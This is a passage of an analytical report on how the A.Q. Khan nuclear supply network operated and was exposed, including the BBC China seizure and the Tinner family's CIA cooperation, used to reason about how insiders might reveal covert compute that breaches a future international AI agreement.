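# The exposure of the A.Q. Khan nuclear network and what it suggests about multi-party breaches of an AI agreement

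## What was the A.Q. Khan network, and why compare it with a covert AI project?

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders, workshops and metal dealers that sold uranium-enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya between the late 1980s and 2003. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme, ran it with long-standing business partners in Dubai, Switzerland, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and elsewhere. Many of the firms that made parts for them did not know what the parts were for. The sales undercut the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the time governments broke the network up in 2003 and 2004, some of its members were giving them information.

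Libya needed helpers in several countries when it set out to buy an enrichment plant. If governments one day agree to limit the computing power that goes into advanced AI, anyone who wants to evade the limit on a large scale will probably need such helpers too, and any of them might reveal the project.

### From buying to selling

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. This raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up only a small part of natural uranium. Uranium at low enrichment fuels civilian power reactors, and at high enrichment it is used in weapons, as the Arms Control Association explained in its coverage of Libya. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that 500 of Pakistan's older centrifuges would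 make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. A buyer who wants weapons therefore wants thousands of centrifuges, along with the pipes, pumps and electrical equipment that connect them.

Khan learned the technology in the Netherlands, where in 1972 he joined a subcontractor of Urenco, the European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes lax supervision. Within a week of starting work, Khan toured the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the more advanced German designs because the plant's operator wanted them translated into Dutch. On 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with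 copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Laufer considers the contacts more important than the designs. Pakistan could not produce much of what an enrichment plant needs, so it bought from firms Khan already knew. It had to buy discreetly because Western governments opposed the programme. In August 1975, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium was already approaching a Dutch company for motor-control equipment. Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and by April 1978 it had enriched uranium for the first time. During this period Khan began working with several European middlemen who were still working with him 25 years later.

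Khan began to shift from buying to selling in the mid-1980s. He reportedly started ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and his laboratory had surplus parts from its first centrifuge, the P-1, as it moved to the faster P-2. He sold abroad through many of the channels he had used for buying. Albright and Hinderstein attribute the sales partly to money, including the wish to keep his foreign partners in business, and partly to pan-Islamism and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology.

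Iran became the first major customer in 1987. In the mid-1990s it received about 500 P-1 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistan's programme and some made under contract. Much of what is public about that sale comes from statements that B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's closest associate in Dubai, gave to Malaysian police (Inspector General of Police, 2004). Tahir said that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, brought in two briefcases to a flat Khan used when visiting Dubai. Khan also approached Iraq in late 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. Middlemen reportedly offered help to Syria, and Egypt is thought to have refused an offer.

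Less is known about North Korea than about the network's other customers. Albright and Hinderstein concluded that it had received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. Daniel Salisbury, in *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. Khan travelled there at least 13 times, and Laufer records the suspicion that he traded enrichment technology for missile technology. How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed. Khan first said that he had acted alone and later that he had followed orders. David Albright and Michael Rietz, who attended a Swiss trial of three network members in 2012, gave the later story little credit in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. They held that Khan had worked outside his government's authority with Iran and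 Libya and had exceeded its permission with North Korea.

### The Libyan order

Libya wanted far more than samples. Writers often date the deal to 1997, when, as Tahir recalled, two Libyans met him and Khan in Istanbul and asked for centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear commitments, later traced the dealings back further. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered Libya the technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because a senior official thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great. Libya bought some technical information from him around 1990 and felt that it had overpaid. It returned to him in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and parts for 200 more.

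Libya placed its large order only after September 2000, when Khan's network delivered two of the newer machines. It asked for 5,000 of them, later raised to 10,000, along with all the supporting equipment. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that such a plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year, and that Libya might have had it assembled in four or five years. The network also sold Libya documents on how to design and build a bomb. The price is uncertain. The usual figure is $100 million, which is what the CIA believed, but George Tenet, then the agency's director, recalled in his memoirs that when American officials put this number to the Libyans, they replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

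By the end of 2003 Libya had nothing close to a working enrichment plant. Many parts for the newer centrifuges had arrived since December 2002, but the IAEA found no rotating parts among them, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without those. Salisbury notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates.

### Who supplied what

Many of the names and roles that follow come from Tahir, who was speaking under police questioning and had strong reason to spread responsibility. The Malaysian police had their own interest because a Malaysian factory was involved, and they argued over several pages that it had broken no rule. Court findings, invoices and IAEA inspections support parts of the account.

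Dubai was the network's hub. Tahir, a Sri Lankan, took over his family's company, SMB Group, when his father died in 1985, and got to know Khan by selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Albright and Hinderstein call him the chief organiser and money man of the sales to Iran and Libya. Workshops elsewhere sent him finished parts under false end-user certificates, the papers that state who will use the goods. His operation repackaged the parts and shipped them on. Dubai's free zone had few meaningful controls, and most of what inspectors later found in Libya had passed through the emirate, some of it more than once.

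In Malaysia, Tahir placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a subsidiary of an oil-services group with a factory in Shah Alam and a permanent staff of about 30. He presented the job as work for the oil and gas industry. The Inspector General of Police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million; Laufer gives $13 million, perhaps confusing the currencies. SCOPE machined 14 types of stationary aluminium part and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. American and Italian authorities removed some of these parts from a ship in October 2003.

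SCOPE became the best-known factory in the affair, but Albright and Hinderstein estimated that it made only 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. If the police figure and the $100 million price are both about right, it earned about 3 per cent of the total. The comparison is rough, because Libya was also paying for uranium, machine tools and designs, but it suggests that little of the profit went to the factory.

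The Tinner family in Switzerland was much closer to them. Friedrich Tinner, a mechanical engineer, had supplied Khan since the 1970s. For the Libyan order he prepared valves and other components, had parts made at several European companies and arranged for the goods to reach Dubai. His son Urs worked in Malaysia as a technical consultant to SCOPE, full-time from April 2002, and imported and set up the machines there. Another son, Marco, owned a company that some of those machines came through, and kept the family firm's accounts. Judges at the 2012 trial presented evidence that the three had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir. In their plea bargain they admitted knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons effort from the late 1990s until June 2003.

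The network's suppliers included a German man and a German firm's subsidiary. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, was responsible for the systems that feed gas into the Libyan plant and draw it out again. He had once worked for Leybold Heraeus, a maker of vacuum equipment that had sold to several secret weapons programmes before it reformed in the early 1990s. Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm, sold SCOPE 300 tonnes of aluminium as round bars and tubes. The police maintained that none of it was subject to export control. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), qualified this by publishing *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). An invoice from June 2002 covers tubes of a high-strength alloy, suitable for the spinning part of the older centrifuge. Such tubes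 were on international lists of dual-use goods (goods with both ordinary and prohibited uses).

The same papers show how one component, the motor housing, moved from country to country. In November 2001 SCOPE's predecessor company bought partly machined aluminium for the housings and had it sent to a Swiss workshop, with Urs Tinner as the contact. Finished housings went from Switzerland to Turkey, where another group fitted the motors. Libya eventually handed some over to the United States, and President George W. Bush held one up for the cameras in Tennessee. Bikar itself bought metal through brokers in Europe, and some of it came from a Russian company.

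Three further countries had smaller or less documented roles:

- In South Africa, Johan Meyer's company Tradefin Engineering built the feed and withdrawal equipment and tried, without success, to make steel rotors for the newer centrifuge. Two men who worked with Lerch, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, took part in the work there.
- Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from imported pieces. Tahir named two Turkish engineers, Gunas Jireh and Selim Alguadis, as suppliers of castings and electrical equipment.
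- The British businessman Peter Griffin, according to Tahir, drew up the plan for a workshop in Libya that would make components locally, supplied a lathe and a furnace for it, and sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training. No court has tried him.

Pakistan provided the designs and the first complete machines. According to Tahir, it also provided uranium hexafluoride, though Laufer mentions inconclusive evidence that the gas came from North Korea. The IAEA listed 13 countries where goods for the large order were made or dispatched, including Japan, South Korea, Italy and Liechtenstein.

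### Why one buyer needed so many people

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network involved more than 50 key people. The figure excludes shop-floor staff and ordinary suppliers, and neither author shows how he arrived at it, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

How tightly Khan directed these people is less clear. Tahir described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy, head or deputy head, but he had an obvious motive to say so, since others had called him the deputy. The IAEA's description is more useful. It said that the know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries. On that account, Khan was hard to replace because he supplied the designs and manuals, but the middlemen were partners who ran their own businesses and chose their subcontractors. A subcontractor might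 know one customer and one drawing, while Tahir knew the Libyans and suppliers in half a dozen countries.

The network involved so many people partly because centrifuges need so many parts. A newer centrifuge has around 100 different components, so 10,000 centrifuges need about a million parts, made from several metals and to fine tolerances. Pakistan's surplus stock was enough to supply Iran in the 1990s, but not to fill an order of this size. Khan's partners matched each component to a workshop with the right materials and equipment, and those workshops had to import metal, machine tools and smaller parts.

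The other reason is concealment. A single European factory making complete centrifuges for Libya would have attracted attention at once, but separate aluminium rings and casings did not. Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to the country's nuclear specialists, who could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts. The network also looked for countries with good workshops and little experience of nuclear trade. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states apply common controls to their exports. Turkey and South Africa were members but enforced the rules badly. Albright and Hinderstein regard that as nearly as helpful to Khan as being outside the group, because firms there could buy from other member states with hardly any check on how the goods would finally be used.

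Spreading the work over many firms therefore both helped and hurt concealment, because each firm understood less of the project but more people saw part of it.

### The comparison with AI

This report compares the Khan network with a covert effort to break an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits large-scale AI development or requires states to declare it. Such an agreement would need to control AI chips, the processors built for training and running large AI models. Anyone trying to break it would want covert AI compute, meaning chips and the sites that house them, hidden from a body or government entitled to know about them. Suppliers, builders and operators in several countries might have to cooperate, and each could then reveal the others. The effort may well involve fewer parties than Khan's network did, because AI chips, unlike centrifuges, arrive finished.

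No binding international limit on AI computing exists as of early December 2026, so a breach of one remains hypothetical. The closest thing to a commitment came out of President Donald Trump's November meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on their content, timing or application. The leaders also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

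Other measures cover chips without capping anyone's computing. In November, ten countries, led by the United States, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a framework for securing supply chains and adds that a planned US–Chinese channel for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet working. The American restrictions on chip sales to China are one country's export rules. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes limits on compute among many proposals for pacing development. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of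 the technology. Anyone who wanted to report hidden computing today could go to a national government, but there is no counterpart of the IAEA for AI.

In both settings, "participant" means any person, firm or government that supplied, moved, paid for or received the goods, knowingly or not. An "unwitting supplier" is a participant who did not know what the goods were for. Neither term implies a crime. The Malaysian police, for example, argued that SCOPE had violated no treaty or Malaysian law, because nothing in force there controlled the parts it made.

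Turning means giving an outside authority information against the network one belongs to. A telephone intercept is not turning, and nor is the work of an agent whom a government has planted from outside. Participants can turn in four ways:

- *Volunteered*: the participant goes to the authority unprompted.
- *Recruited*: the participant cooperates at an intelligence service's approach or under its pressure.
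- *After arrest*: the participant talks once caught.
- *Customer disclosure*: a buyer government reveals its suppliers, as Libya did from December 2003.

These differ in how much the authority has to know beforehand. A volunteer, or a buyer that confesses unprompted, can alert an authority that suspects nothing. But the authority must already know who someone is before it can recruit or arrest them.

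## How did the network come apart between 2000 and 2004?

British and American intelligence services knew that Khan was running an international supply network more than three years before they moved against it. They watched it until October 2003, when German and Italian authorities, working with them, stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The British and American governments then used the cargo as evidence in dealing with Libya, Malaysia and Pakistan, and within four months Khan had confessed on television. Libya disclosed its suppliers late in this sequence, after the services had identified several of the main ones.

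### What the services knew, and when

The CIA heard as early as 1989 that Khan was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), which draws on interviews with current and former officials. Robert Einhorn read about the Iranian link when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991. He recalled that he and his colleagues knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was importing. In late 1998 American intelligence picked up evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology to North Korea for missiles. In January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, raised the matter with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who replied that Pakistan's cooperation with North Korea covered only conventional weapons.

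The best public source for the years that followed is the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler. The committee's five members could read the secret assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which weighs intelligence for British ministers, and they summarized several in the review. Two American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the review accurately reflected what the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had shared with each other.

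| Date | What the JIC had concluded |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | Somebody was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and there was evidence linking Khan to the trade. The picture was still incomplete. |
| September 2000 | The network was expanding in order to mass-produce parts for large enrichment plants. |
| March 2002 | Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan, ran the network through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. Tahir was one of his helpers. |
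| July 2002 | The network was central to every aspect of Libya's nuclear weapons programme. |
| January 2003 | Libya might make dangerous progress with the network's help. |

Libya placed its large order only after September 2000, so the JIC noticed the network's expansion at about the time of the order. It took another year and a half to produce an assessment of the whole organisation. In the following months, intelligence reports added more people in the supply chain, the names of shipping companies and details of banks in several countries. The JIC came to see the network as something new, a private business that offered a buyer everything needed to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. It feared that Khan might also sell warhead designs.

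American intelligence agencies had reached similar conclusions. A presidential commission later compared their judgements with what inspectors found in Libya. *Case Study* (2005), the commission's account, reported that by 2000 the agencies had information about centrifuge shipments from the network to Libya. In 1999 they had estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they brought the date forward to 2007. The commission found the 2007 date unrealistic and criticised analysts for often treating the purchase of equipment as if it were the ability to use it.

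Khan had become easier to watch partly because of events in Pakistan. General Pervez Musharraf seized power there in October 1999, imposed audits on Khan's laboratory and eventually removed him as its head. Demand from Libya was growing at the same time, and Khan looked to South Africa and Malaysia for equipment. Foreign intelligence services had found it extremely hard to get inside his circle in Pakistan, but telephone calls and emails among workshops and traders abroad gave them an opening. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was most likely how the Americans took advantage of Khan's shift abroad.

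### Eavesdropping and human sources

Officials have spoken proudly of the intelligence work against the network but have been vague about their methods. In a speech on 11 February 2004, President Bush said that operatives had shadowed the network's members around the world, recorded their conversations and penetrated their operations (White House, *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD*, 2004). Six days earlier, George Tenet had credited both technical intelligence and human sources, and said that American spies had penetrated the network over several years (*Remarks as prepared*, 2004). In a later talk he went further, saying of Khan that "we were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms", which could describe hidden microphones as well as an informant.

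There is good evidence of eavesdropping. The Los Angeles Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted Khan's communications. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* cites an unnamed Libyan source who said CIA officers played the Libyans a tape of a 1997 meeting in Casablanca attended only by Khan, Tahir and two Libyan officials. The source inferred that Tahir had worn a hidden microphone and was the CIA's informant, but this inference is weak because a tape of a meeting does not show who made it. Tahir placed the Casablanca meeting later, between 1998 and 2002, and Malaysia detained him in May 2004 although the source believed the Americans had promised him safety. If the tape exists and its date is right, someone was recording Khan's sales talks well before the JIC's assessment of April 2000.

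The case for human sources rests mainly on the American commission, which had access to classified material. *Case Study* calls the penetration of the network "invaluable" for understanding Libya's nuclear programme and rates the contribution of technical intelligence as limited. These findings suggest that people inside the network, or close to it, supplied much of the important information. But the commission withheld the details as classified and did not explain what it meant by penetration. The term could also cover an agent whom a government planted in the network from outside, and that agent's reports would not count as a member turning against the network.

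### The seizure of the BBC China

In August 2003 Western intelligence learned that centrifuge parts were leaving the SCOPE factory in Malaysia for Libya. Published accounts disagree about the source. The Los Angeles Times reported that British intelligence received a tip. *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* (Broad, Sanger and Bonner, 2004), in the New York Times, reported that the CIA had penetrated the factory. In *Urs Tinner* (2006), a review of the press coverage for Arms Control Wonk, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis found that the German magazine Focus and the American author Ron Suskind had both identified Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant at SCOPE, as an American intelligence informant connected to the seizure. Time's Libyan source suspected that the informant was Tahir.

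The official accounts do not settle the matter. Bush credited "our penetration of the network", and the American commission referred to several "innovative collection efforts" that it could not describe. The Privy Counsellors conceded that luck had played an important part in a breakthrough that they did not identify. Some of these versions could be true together, since the CIA and MI6 were working closely and a warning from one informant might have reached both.

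The route is less disputed. According to Broad and colleagues, five large containers left Malaysia by sea and American satellites followed them to Dubai. Someone there relabelled the contents as used machinery and moved them to the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship. Suskind wrote that Tenet and Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, told Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney about the shipment in advance. Lewis repeated this account but complained that Suskind's book lacked citations.

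German and Italian authorities stopped the ship BBC China after it had come through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya. Governments use the term "interdiction" for stopping and searching a shipment on its way to the buyer. The ship went to Taranto in southern Italy, where it was searched on 4 October 2003. Most accounts say the searchers removed five containers, although Der Spiegel counted six. The ship's manifest described the contents as "used machine parts".

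The Inspector General of Police later published an inventory of nine types of aluminium part, packed in wooden boxes bearing the SCOPE logo and totalling 25,442 pieces. There were 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, along with 4,525 flanges, 10,549 positioners and smaller numbers of other parts. The three matching figures suggest that the consignment was meant for about 2,200 centrifuges, a little over a fifth of the 10,000 that Libya had ordered. None of the listed parts was a rotor, so the shipment could not have given Libya a working centrifuge, but it was physical proof that Libya was still buying centrifuge parts.

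Tahir told the police that the operation had missed other goods. He said the same ship carried aluminium castings and a dynamo that the Turkish engineer Gunas Jireh had supplied for Libya's workshop, and that nobody seized them. About two weeks after the search, he said, he sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators on behalf of Selim Alguadis, another Turkish supplier, and they also arrived without trouble. The police cited this as a reason to be sceptical of the whole affair. A simpler explanation is that the intelligence services knew a lot about what left one Malaysian factory and less about shipments from Turkey. That would be consistent with an informant at SCOPE, though Tahir's word is the only evidence for the missed cargo.

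### From the seizure to Khan's confession

Libya was already talking to Britain and the United States when the BBC China reached Taranto. A son of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had approached MI6 in March 2003, and intelligence officers had met the Libyans on and off through the summer, but the talks had not yet produced an agreement. The two governments now confronted the Libyans with what they had found. Tenet recalled that the officers deliberately showed how much they already knew, and that the Libyans produced their weapon design only once they accepted that the Americans knew the programme was for weapons. Libya had its own reasons to settle with the West, but the American commission considered the seizure a critical factor in the decision.

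On the evening of 10 November, representatives of the CIA and MI6 visited the director of the Special Branch, the intelligence arm of the Malaysian police. They told him about a Pakistani nuclear expert, Tahir and SCOPE, and the boxes at Taranto. The prime minister learned of this three days later and ordered an investigation. Everything Tahir told the Malaysian police therefore came after foreign intelligence services had given them his name and described what he did.

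On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, two of the men behind the South African part of the order, immediately understood what this meant for them. They exchanged text messages, quoted by Lewis, that read "They fed us to the dogs" and "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". American, British and IAEA teams arrived in Libya in January 2004. A military aircraft flew the most sensitive items to the United States, including the warhead designs in a sealed pouch.

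The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials took the Libyan evidence to Musharraf before the December announcement. Two days after the announcement, Broad, Rohde and Sanger wrote in *Inquiry Suggests Pakistanis Sold Nuclear Secrets* that intelligence agencies and international inspectors had forced Pakistan to question Khan's aides. A report attributed to the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, gives a similar order of events and says that the government began its inquiry after Iran and then Libya had reached agreements over their programmes.

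The American and Pakistani governments disagreed about what Pakistan had known before then. A State Department spokesman said that the United States had been giving Pakistan information for years, which Musharraf disputed in an interview cited in the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Both may have been describing the same exchanges, since former Pakistani officials told the Los Angeles Times that the earlier American warnings were too vague to act on.

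Khan appeared on television on 4 February 2004, apologised to the nation and accepted that many of the reported sales had taken place at his initiative. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* notes that Khan denied any government official had authorised the sales. It adds that he traced the investigation to evidence that "some countries" had given to international agencies, which the association took to mean Iran and Libya. Musharraf pardoned him at once. Khan stayed under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him.

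### Was it right to wait?

"We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," Einhorn, who left the State Department in August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times. He remembered that officials who wanted to stop the network at once lost an argument to others who wanted to wait until they understood it well enough to eliminate it completely.

The intelligence services had a serious case for waiting. A raid in 2000 might have closed a workshop or exposed a middleman, but it would also have warned everyone else, and Khan's partners had shown that they could find new workshops in new countries. The Privy Counsellors explained that the services held off to learn the network's full extent and more about its other customers' nuclear programmes. The American agencies were also protecting their sources. A former intelligence officer said that acting on a report could have given away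 a collection system worth millions of dollars, or one crucial source. Tenet told the Senate that people like Khan can adapt after every public success against them, according to Rediff's *Others may learn from A Q Khan's experience* (2004). On that reasoning, a government that expects to surprise a network only once should wait until it can hit most of it.

Early action was harder still because nobody could stop Khan himself without Pakistan's cooperation. He was a national hero there, especially after the nuclear tests of 1998, and Sharif's flat denial in 1999 had shown that a general warning achieved little. Richard Falkenrath, who worked at the National Security Council in 2001, recalled officials asking what Pakistan would tolerate. By late 2003, officials had a seized cargo and a customer's own records, so Musharraf could no longer plausibly dismiss the matter. John Wolf, then an assistant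 secretary of state, called the affair "a textbook case of government doing things right".

Some of the delay had little to do with gathering evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and officials were reluctant to endanger that help. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government is holding back to protect an alliance or to gather evidence.

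Critics point first to the warhead drawings, which Libyan officials later said Khan had delivered in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the services had identified Libya as a suspected customer. Two weapons specialists who examined the papers described about 100 production drawings for a warhead that China had tested in 1966 and later provided to Pakistan. Hundreds of pages of notes and other documents came with them, some of which appeared to record lengthy instruction by Chinese experts. The specialists thought the set was an excellent starting point for anyone trying to build a bomb. Wolf did not know whether the British or Americans had learned of the delivery before Libya gave up its programme. According to *Case Study*, American intelligence discovered that the network was Libya's source for a weapon design, but the commission gave no date.

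The network also kept shipping machinery. The JIC knew by March 2002 that Khan had production in Malaysia, and SCOPE sent all four of its shipments after that, beginning in December. In 2008 the IAEA found that the network had passed much of its material to customers in electronic form, and Dawn reported the agency's concern that the number of possible recipients was unlimited. It is unclear how much of that an earlier raid would have prevented, because the copying may have begun before the services understood what Khan was doing.

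George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, saw no gain from waiting. He pointed out that Iran had obtained at least centrifuge equipment and nobody knew what North Korea had received. His objection applies more to the 1990s than to the period after April 2000, because Iran received its large delivery of centrifuges in the mid-1990s. The CIA had heard about Khan's dealings with Iran years earlier, but American officials wrongly thought those dealings had declined.

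Defenders of the decision to wait can answer that Libya gained very little from its purchases. The Los Angeles Times (2008), citing the IAEA's findings, reported that Libya had never managed to start enriching uranium. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, blames the country's weak scientific and industrial base, which limited what it could do with the equipment and designs. But officials did not know this at the time. The American estimate in 2001 was that Libya was perhaps six years from a bomb, so they accepted a greater risk than Libya turned out to pose.

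Investigators told the Los Angeles Times that the network's members realised they were under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002. One senior investigator, who had interviewed some of them, said they had "a long time to destroy evidence". This is the hardest point for the defenders to answer. But the statements are anonymous, and they fit poorly with the fact that the network kept shipping centrifuge parts for more than a year. Perhaps only some members knew about the surveillance, or perhaps Libya was paying too well for them to stop.

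If the investigators were right, the case for waiting was much stronger in 2000 and 2001 than later. The services had fragments then, and they learned more names each month they kept the investigation secret. By July 2002 they knew of the Dubai hub and the Malaysian production, and understood how important the network was to Libya. The network's members were already destroying the records that would have shown the rest. By January 2003, nine months before the BBC China reached Taranto, the JIC's assessments had become alarming enough that, in the Privy Counsellors' judgement, letting Khan continue would have been dangerous.

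Because of the missing records, investigators still could not establish in 2005 whether the network had sold the warhead plans to customers they had not identified.

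## Why did the Tinner family work for the CIA, and what was their help worth?

Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner are the only suppliers known to have changed sides before governments exposed the network. They took money from the CIA while they were still Khan's business partners, and American officials have credited them with a large part in his downfall. Public evidence about their work is limited because the CIA has declined to discuss the family, the Tinners said little about it in court, and the Swiss government destroyed most of their files. The people who did talk disagree about who approached whom, and when.

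### When did the cooperation begin?

*In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals*, Broad and Sanger's August 2008 investigation for the New York Times, reported that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he eventually persuaded his father and brother to join him. In early 2003 the family met CIA officers at a hotel in Innsbruck to discuss terms. Marco later signed a contract, dated 21 June 2003, in the Swiss village of Jenins. The contract was with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company that had an address three blocks from the White House but was not listed in any business directory. On paper, the company was buying the Tinners' rights to make certain vacuum equipment for $1 million, payable to a firm Marco had set up in the British Virgin Islands.

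Almost everyone behind this account spoke anonymously. American officials gave 2000 as the start date, and a European intelligence official described the hotel meeting and the contract. The main exception is Gary Samore, who ran the National Security Council's nonproliferation office under President Bill Clinton when the operation began and called the relationship "very significant". Clinton's term ended in January 2001, so if Samore saw the results while in office, the cooperation must have started well before 2003.

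Friedrich told a different story to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court in Bellinzona in September 2012. He said that he alone had made the first contact with the CIA, and that he later informed his sons and expected them to take part. The contract with Big Black River, which he dated to 18 June 2003, formalized the arrangement. Albright and Rietz noted that his answers made the cooperation appear to have started only that year, and that Urs did not contradict him. However, *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* (Jordans and Keaten, 2012) reports that prosecutors saw evidence of cooperation since "at least" 18 June 2003, which leaves room for an earlier start.

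Apart from the contract, Friedrich's version rests on his own word, and nobody tested it much. The defendants had already confessed, so the court heard no evidence at the main hearing, as the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011) had said it would not. Four years earlier, Friedrich had told a Times reporter, "I have an agreement not to talk." A 2003 start was also convenient because it placed the cooperation after the crimes. Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2014 123* (2014), a later ruling by the same court, notes that it convicted the Tinners for their conduct from 1998 or 1999 until June 2003, the month of the contract. The later start also spares the CIA from explaining why a paid informant spent three years helping to equip Libya. But it did not help Friedrich with the judges, who wanted to know why the family had not come forward sooner.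 If Urs had been reporting since 2000, that would have been part of an answer.

A Swiss parliamentary committee gave a third version in January 2009. Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting* quotes the committee's finding that six CIA agents approached Marco on 21 June 2003 with what they said was a search warrant, and "got Marco Tinner to cooperate". American agents had no power to carry out searches in Switzerland. If Friedrich's date for the contract is right, the agents came three days after the family had reached a deal, a discrepancy nobody has explained.

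In all three versions, the CIA had an arrangement with the whole family by late June 2003, but the versions conflict on whether Urs or his father made the first contact. Urs was probably working for the agency before then, given Samore's statement and the number of American officials who said so, but that conclusion relies heavily on anonymous sources.

The Tinners are best counted as recruits. The judges concluded that the family had feared the consequences of refusing, which implies that the CIA had asked for their help, although Friedrich's account, taken alone, could describe a volunteer. So the CIA must have known about them before it approached them. It would not have needed an informant to learn of them, because Friedrich had worked with Khan since the mid-1970s and European authorities had repeatedly questioned his exports.

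### What did the CIA pay?

| Payment to the Tinners | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| From Tahir | 22.5 million Swiss francs | The judges, from evidence they presented at the trial |
| From the CIA under the June 2003 contract | $1 million | Friedrich in court, and a European intelligence official |
| From the CIA's front company, December 2003 to January 2004 | 800,000 Swiss francs | The judges, from the same evidence |
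| From the CIA in daily rates, fees and purchases of goods | Unknown | Friedrich and Marco in court |
| From the CIA in total, over four years | Up to $10 million | Unnamed American officials |

The judges put the family's income from all sources at 25.6 million francs. Without Tahir's share, that leaves 3.1 million, which has to cover the 800,000 francs from the front company and anything else the CIA paid into accounts the court knew about. The American officials' figure of $10 million would have been at least 12 million francs at the exchange rates of the time, far more than the 3.1 million. Some of the difference may be cash, since the officials also spoke of a suitcase full of it, and some may have gone into accounts that investigators never found. The judges suspected the Tinners of hiding money, and one judge told Marco, who kept the books, that he did not believe him. The officials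 may also have exaggerated, or counted money that the agency promised but did not pay.

Even if the CIA paid the Tinners $10 million, Khan's network paid them more. Tahir had fallen behind on his bills, so the agency did not need to outbid him.

The CIA's payments also covered a loss that suppliers face when they leave such a business. The Tinners could no longer sell the network the specialised valves they had made for it, and few honest customers would have wanted them. According to Friedrich, the CIA bought goods of this kind. Albright and Rietz calculated from an invoice that the network's order for 1,500 valves could have been worth up to 3 million francs. Marco complained in court that the Americans had still not paid for them in full.

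### Fear and unpaid bills

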